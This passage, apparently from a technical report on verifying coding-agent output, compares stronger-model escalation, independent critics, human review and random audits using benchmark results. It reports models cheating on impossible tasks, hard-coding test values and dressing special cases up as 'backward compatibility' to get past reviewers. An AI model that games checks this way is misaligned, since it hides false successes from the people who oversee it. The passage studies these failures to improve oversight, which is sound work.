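A stronger model solves more tasks, but it isn't always less likely to game a check. Cheating rates on impossible tasks show no steady trend with capability. More capable models generally cheated more in ImpossibleBench, but among the Claude 5.5 models that Ghosh tested, the mid-range Sonnet cheated far more often than either Haiku or Opus. How a developer trained a model seems to matter at least as much as how capable it is, so an operator has to measure how often the particular models in its hierarchy cheat. The top level also receives the tasks that every lower level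 failed to solve. Some of those will be impossible as written, and the incentive to cheat is strongest on impossible tasks.

A stronger model's honest errors are also harder to catch. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, had models of different sizes solve school maths problems, and GPT-4o mini judged all the solutions without seeing the correct answers. It accepted 12% of the smallest model's wrong solutions and 55% of those from a model 28 times larger. Iyengar's measurements with fixed tests showed the same trend.

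This can cancel much of the benefit of escalating. Suppose a weak model is wrong on 60% of tasks and the check passes 12% of its errors, while a strong model is wrong on 20% and the check passes 55%. The weak model produces 7.2 false successes per 100 tasks and the strong one 11. The strong model's accepted results are still slightly more reliable, with 12% of them wrong compared with 15% for the weak model. An orchestrator that moves a task to a stronger model should therefore also apply a stricter check.

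Rajput and colleagues also tested different judges. On harder maths problems, GPT-4o mini accepted 42% of a small model's errors and GPT-4.1 accepted only 5%. They object that GPT-4.1 escalated 46% of answers to the expensive model although only 39% were wrong, which uses up the money a cascade is meant to save. But about 37 of every 46 escalations were justified. GPT-4.1 wrongly rejected only around 15% of the correct answers, so most of the escalation cost came from the small model's frequent errors.

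### An independent critic

A reviewing model can be useful without being stronger than the agent. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 17 ways of checking an agent's work. They tested seven coding models on about 30 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and about 30 bug fixes from SWE-bench, and ran each task three times. The table gives the average change in the share of tasks solved, in percentage points, and the total cost as a multiple of the same agent's cost without the extra checking.

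| Design | Terminal-Bench: gain | Cost | SWE-bench: gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions at the start to check the work (2 designs) | 1.2 to 3.3 | 1.03–1.08 | −1.1 to 3.9 | 0.93–0.94 |
| Reminders during the work (3) | 3.5 to 5.4 | 0.90–1.12 | −0.3 to 3.6 | 0.85–0.89 |
| Completion gate that rejects the work (3) | 2.1 to 6.0 | 1.60–1.76 | 4.1 to 6.2 | 1.48–1.56 |
| Completion gate that asks early for a recheck (1) | 4.8 | 1.13 | 4.1 | 1.20 |
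| Independent critic (4) | 5.9 to 9.5 | 1.13–1.25 | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.00–1.04 |

A completion gate stops an agent when it tries to finish and sends it back to check its own work. The four gates missing from the table raised scores by 0.7 to 4.5 points on Terminal-Bench and by almost nothing on SWE-bench. After a rejection, agents typically took 12 to 19 more steps and nearly always changed files. These changes sometimes did harm. In one run, an agent that was asked to recheck its work pushed test content to the branches it was supposed to deliver, left it there and failed the task.

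The critic was always Qwen3.7-Plus, which costs about a sixth as much per input token as the most expensive coding model. It started with an empty conversation, received the task and the agent's changes, and could run its own checks in the agent's workspace but not edit the work. The agent then revised its work using the critic's findings. On one task, MiniMax-M2.5 had to write a pattern that finds dates in a log. Its own tests passed, but the critic tried a line with the date before the network address, and the pattern missed the date. On another, an agent translated a COBOL program into Python. The critic tried a subtraction with a negative result and found that the Python version wrote a minus sign where COBOL's format has none. Both agents fixed their errors and passed.

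In two of the four critic designs, the critic also read the log of the agent's steps. These two did better on Terminal-Bench but not on SWE-bench, and reviews with the log cost 29% to 43% more. Having the critic also examine the agent's claims, instead of starting from the task's requirements alone, made no consistent difference. Zhang and colleagues recommend giving the critic only the task and the changes.

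More reviewing helped somewhat. On Terminal-Bench, agents solved 62.7% of tasks with one critic and one round of revision, and 66.1% with four rounds. Using four critics with a single combined revision cost 19% less and solved 65.8%. A second round raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi K2.7 Code's from 60.7% to 58.3%.

With so few tasks, the figure for any one model could move by several points by chance, so the order of the four critic designs is uncertain. Their general advantage is better supported, since all four gained on both benchmarks. It also appeared on 18 visual tasks, such as games and spreadsheets, where people compared the agents' work without knowing how each agent had produced it. Work revised after a review had a win rate 13 to 24 percentage points above its loss rate. Instructions and reminders lost slightly more often than they won, and the one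 gate tested had a win rate 2.7 points above its loss rate.

A separate critic may not be necessary if the agent has to measure its own work objectively. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) had agents build three-dimensional designs from written requirements. When the agents built the part and declared it done, 22 of 156 runs ended in a valid shape that failed a requirement. Requiring them to measure the part before claiming success cut this to 5, and a separate checker cut it to 4, so taking measurements seems to have mattered much more than who took them.

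### Findings and verdicts

These gains seem to conflict with BOBA-Bench, where models judging finished code were right only 53% of the time. The tasks were different, but the most important difference is that BOBA-Bench scores a single verdict, while Zhang and colleagues score the work after the agent has acted on the findings. Running the code doesn't explain the gap, because the BOBA-Bench reviewers could run it too. Cuadron and Gupta report that the reviewers' own tests exercised the code in 94% to 98% of reviews, and that this hardly changed the verdicts.

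The best reviewer in BOBA-Bench, Claude Opus 5.5, rejected 23% of wrong implementations and 8% of correct ones. Suppose it reviews 100 results, of which 55 are correct, roughly the rate on Terminal-Bench before any review. It flags about 10 of the 45 wrong results and 4 of the 55 correct ones. If the agent repairs half of the wrong results the reviewer flagged and nearly always leaves correct work intact, as agents did in BOBA-Bench, the number of correct results rises by about 5, which is close to the gains in the table. If an orchestrator instead used the same verdicts only to decide what to accept, 41% of the accepted results would still be wrong, compared with 45% without any review.

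A poor judge can still be a useful critic. The agent can test a finding such as "this line has the date first and your pattern misses it", and a mistaken finding wastes little effort. A lack of findings is much less informative, because even with the best critic design, 35% of the Terminal-Bench results were wrong. An orchestrator should send a critic's findings back to the agent but shouldn't treat its approval as proof.

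It also makes sense to use a different model as the critic. In BOBA-Bench, Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own wrong implementations and 75% of other models'. A critic from the same family can still help, though. Qwen3.7-Max gained between 10.7 and 19 points on Terminal-Bench with one.

Reviewing models are improving quickly at finding faults. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests reviewing agents on 1,000 past changes to public software projects, each with a bug that people later confirmed. The agent isn't told there is a bug, and it succeeds if the bug is among its five most serious comments. Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, which is five months older. Performance fell by as much as 25.5% on one company's private code, where a reviewer more often needs to know the rest of the project.

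This benchmark measures only how many known bugs a reviewer finds. It doesn't penalize a reviewer for making five complaints about every change, good or bad, so a reviewer whose verdicts are nearly random could still score high. Yang and colleagues also found that reviewing agents seldom run the code and sometimes believe a misleading description or comment. An agent that presents a special case as "backward compatibility" benefits from that weakness.

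### People as reviewers

Most designs put a person at the top of the hierarchy, but people often don't look at agents' work. On GitHub, a developer or agent proposes a change in a pull request, which a person or an AI can review before it joins the main code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents and found no review for 61% of them. Of the rest, 59% were reviewed only by AI and 10% only by people. People took part in reviewing about 16% of all the pull requests.

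That figure is partly due to the projects themselves. In those that also had pull requests written by people, a person took part in reviewing 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human ones. But 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a formatting error, compared with 2% on human ones. Some people may also have read an agent's change without commenting, especially if they had asked for the change.

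Reviewers also seem to become more lenient with agents' work as they review more of it. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests in 2025. Approvals rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second, and comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth to the last. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so a general rise in leniency doesn't explain the results.

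This pattern fits automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. Yu and colleagues lean towards that explanation because approvals rose most among the reviewers whose comments fell most. But an approval needs fewer comments than a request for changes, so comments would fall as approvals rose even if people read just as carefully. The agents may also have improved. Without knowing which approved changes were wrong, nobody can tell whether the reviewers became careless or were right to trust the agents more.

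Reviewing agents' work also takes effort. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human code. Gəruslu (2026), in *Human Oversight and Overload*, argues from practitioners' opinions that constant checking and too many suggestions wear engineers down. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026) points to earlier evidence that developers avoid the work of understanding code when their priority is to finish a task. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that people may accept an agent's detailed, authoritative description without enough scrutiny. A hierarchy that escalates too much could therefore make the people at its top level worse at reviewing.

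Some people have the opposite bias. In a survey of 239 practitioners, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) found that most reported less initial trust in AI-written pull requests. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) showed 111 students and 14 professionals two patches for each of four security flaws and asked which was better. AI models had written both patches, but the researchers then told participants that a person had written one of them. Most participants ignored this, but some switched to the supposedly human patch.

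None of these studies measured how often people approve wrong work by agents. Yang and colleagues cite the closest evidence, a controlled study with expert developers. Developers who received an AI-written review found more of the minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and they saved no time. The review had drawn their attention to the problems it listed. If a person and a reviewing model both look at a change, the person should probably form an opinion before reading the model's comments, or they may miss the same problems the model missed.

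### Comparing the levels fairly

We can't rank the three levels from existing studies because each used different tasks and a different measure of success. CRBugBench, Yang and colleagues' benchmark, comes closest to comparing models with people. Half of its public tasks involve bugs that developers noticed only after the change was merged, and Opus 5 found 64.2% of those. This suggests that reviewing models can find many bugs that people missed. But the benchmark contains only bugs that somebody eventually found, and its design fixes the human score at 100% on one half and 0% on the other. Many of the changes also predate coding agents, so they contain few gamed checks.

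A fair comparison would start from accepted results of ordinary agent work that experts have checked independently. The stronger model, the reviewing model and the people would judge the same results with the same information, including the log and the means to run the code, without knowing who wrote them. The people would have to be working developers with a normal workload, since volunteers who know they are in a study may read more carefully. Researchers would record how much correct work each judge rejects and how much wrong work it accepts, counting honest errors and gamed checks separately. They would also record the time and money spent.

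Comparisons of the three would also need to follow the task to its end, because a stronger model may judge the old patch poorly and still write a better one, and a critic's value appears only after the revision. Each level should therefore have the same budget, and plain retries and extra tests should be compared at that budget too.

Finally, the researchers should report which wrong results all the levels accepted, because the share of wrong results that get past every level is the *u* in the formula at the start of this section. Suppose a person and a model each miss 30% of wrong results. If their misses are independent, only 9% get past both, but if they miss the same ones, 30% do. An operator could therefore sensibly prefer a less accurate reviewer whose mistakes differ from those of the other levels.

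### Auditing accepted results

Even a perfect judge at the top of the hierarchy can't correct work that is never escalated. A person can instead pick accepted results at random and check them thoroughly. Because this selection doesn't depend on a trigger, a false success is as likely to be picked as any other result, however convincing it looks.

An operator might want to show that fewer than 2% of accepted results are false. If the true rate were 2%, the chance that *n* randomly chosen results all turned out correct would be 0.98^*n*. The operator needs the smallest *n* that makes this 5% or less:

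*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 = 148.3, rounded up to 149

If all 149 results prove correct, the operator can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 2%. Showing that it is below 5% would take 59 results, all correct, and showing that it is below 1% would take 299. A person who spends 20 minutes on each result would need about 50 hours to check 149.

This test is demanding because even if the true rate is 1%, comfortably below the target, the chance that all 149 are correct is only 22%. An operator can instead plan to tolerate one false result, but then needs 236 results to reach the same conclusion. The operator has to choose the plan beforehand, because continuing to sample until the numbers look good would invalidate the calculation.

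The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every false success. If they miss half, 149 clean results show only that the rate is below 4%, and the operator needs 299 to show that it is below 2%. The operator can measure how many auditors miss by mixing known false successes into the sample. This may also keep auditors alert, since people who find nothing wrong for weeks are likely to read less carefully. Auditors should have hidden tests or other evidence that the original check didn't use, or they may repeat its mistakes.

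A system's own statistics can't show how many errors its judge misses. Rajput and colleagues ran a cascade on school maths problems. Whenever its judge rejected an answer, a stronger model wrote a replacement, and they repeatedly retrained the small model on these replacements. The judge's estimate of the share of delivered answers that were wrong stayed at about 3%. The true share varied between 14% and 32%, because retraining made the small model worse and the judge didn't detect the decline. This was a single training run with older models, but in any hierarchy, an error that the check accepts also counts as a success in every figure computed from that check.

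An audit can estimate the number of false successes but removes few of them. If 2% of 10,000 accepted results are false, a sample of 149 will contain about three of the 200. But each one the auditor finds can lead to others. An auditor who finds a date parser with a special case for 29 February 2024 can search the other accepted patches for values copied from their tests, and the operator can add that search to the acceptance check.
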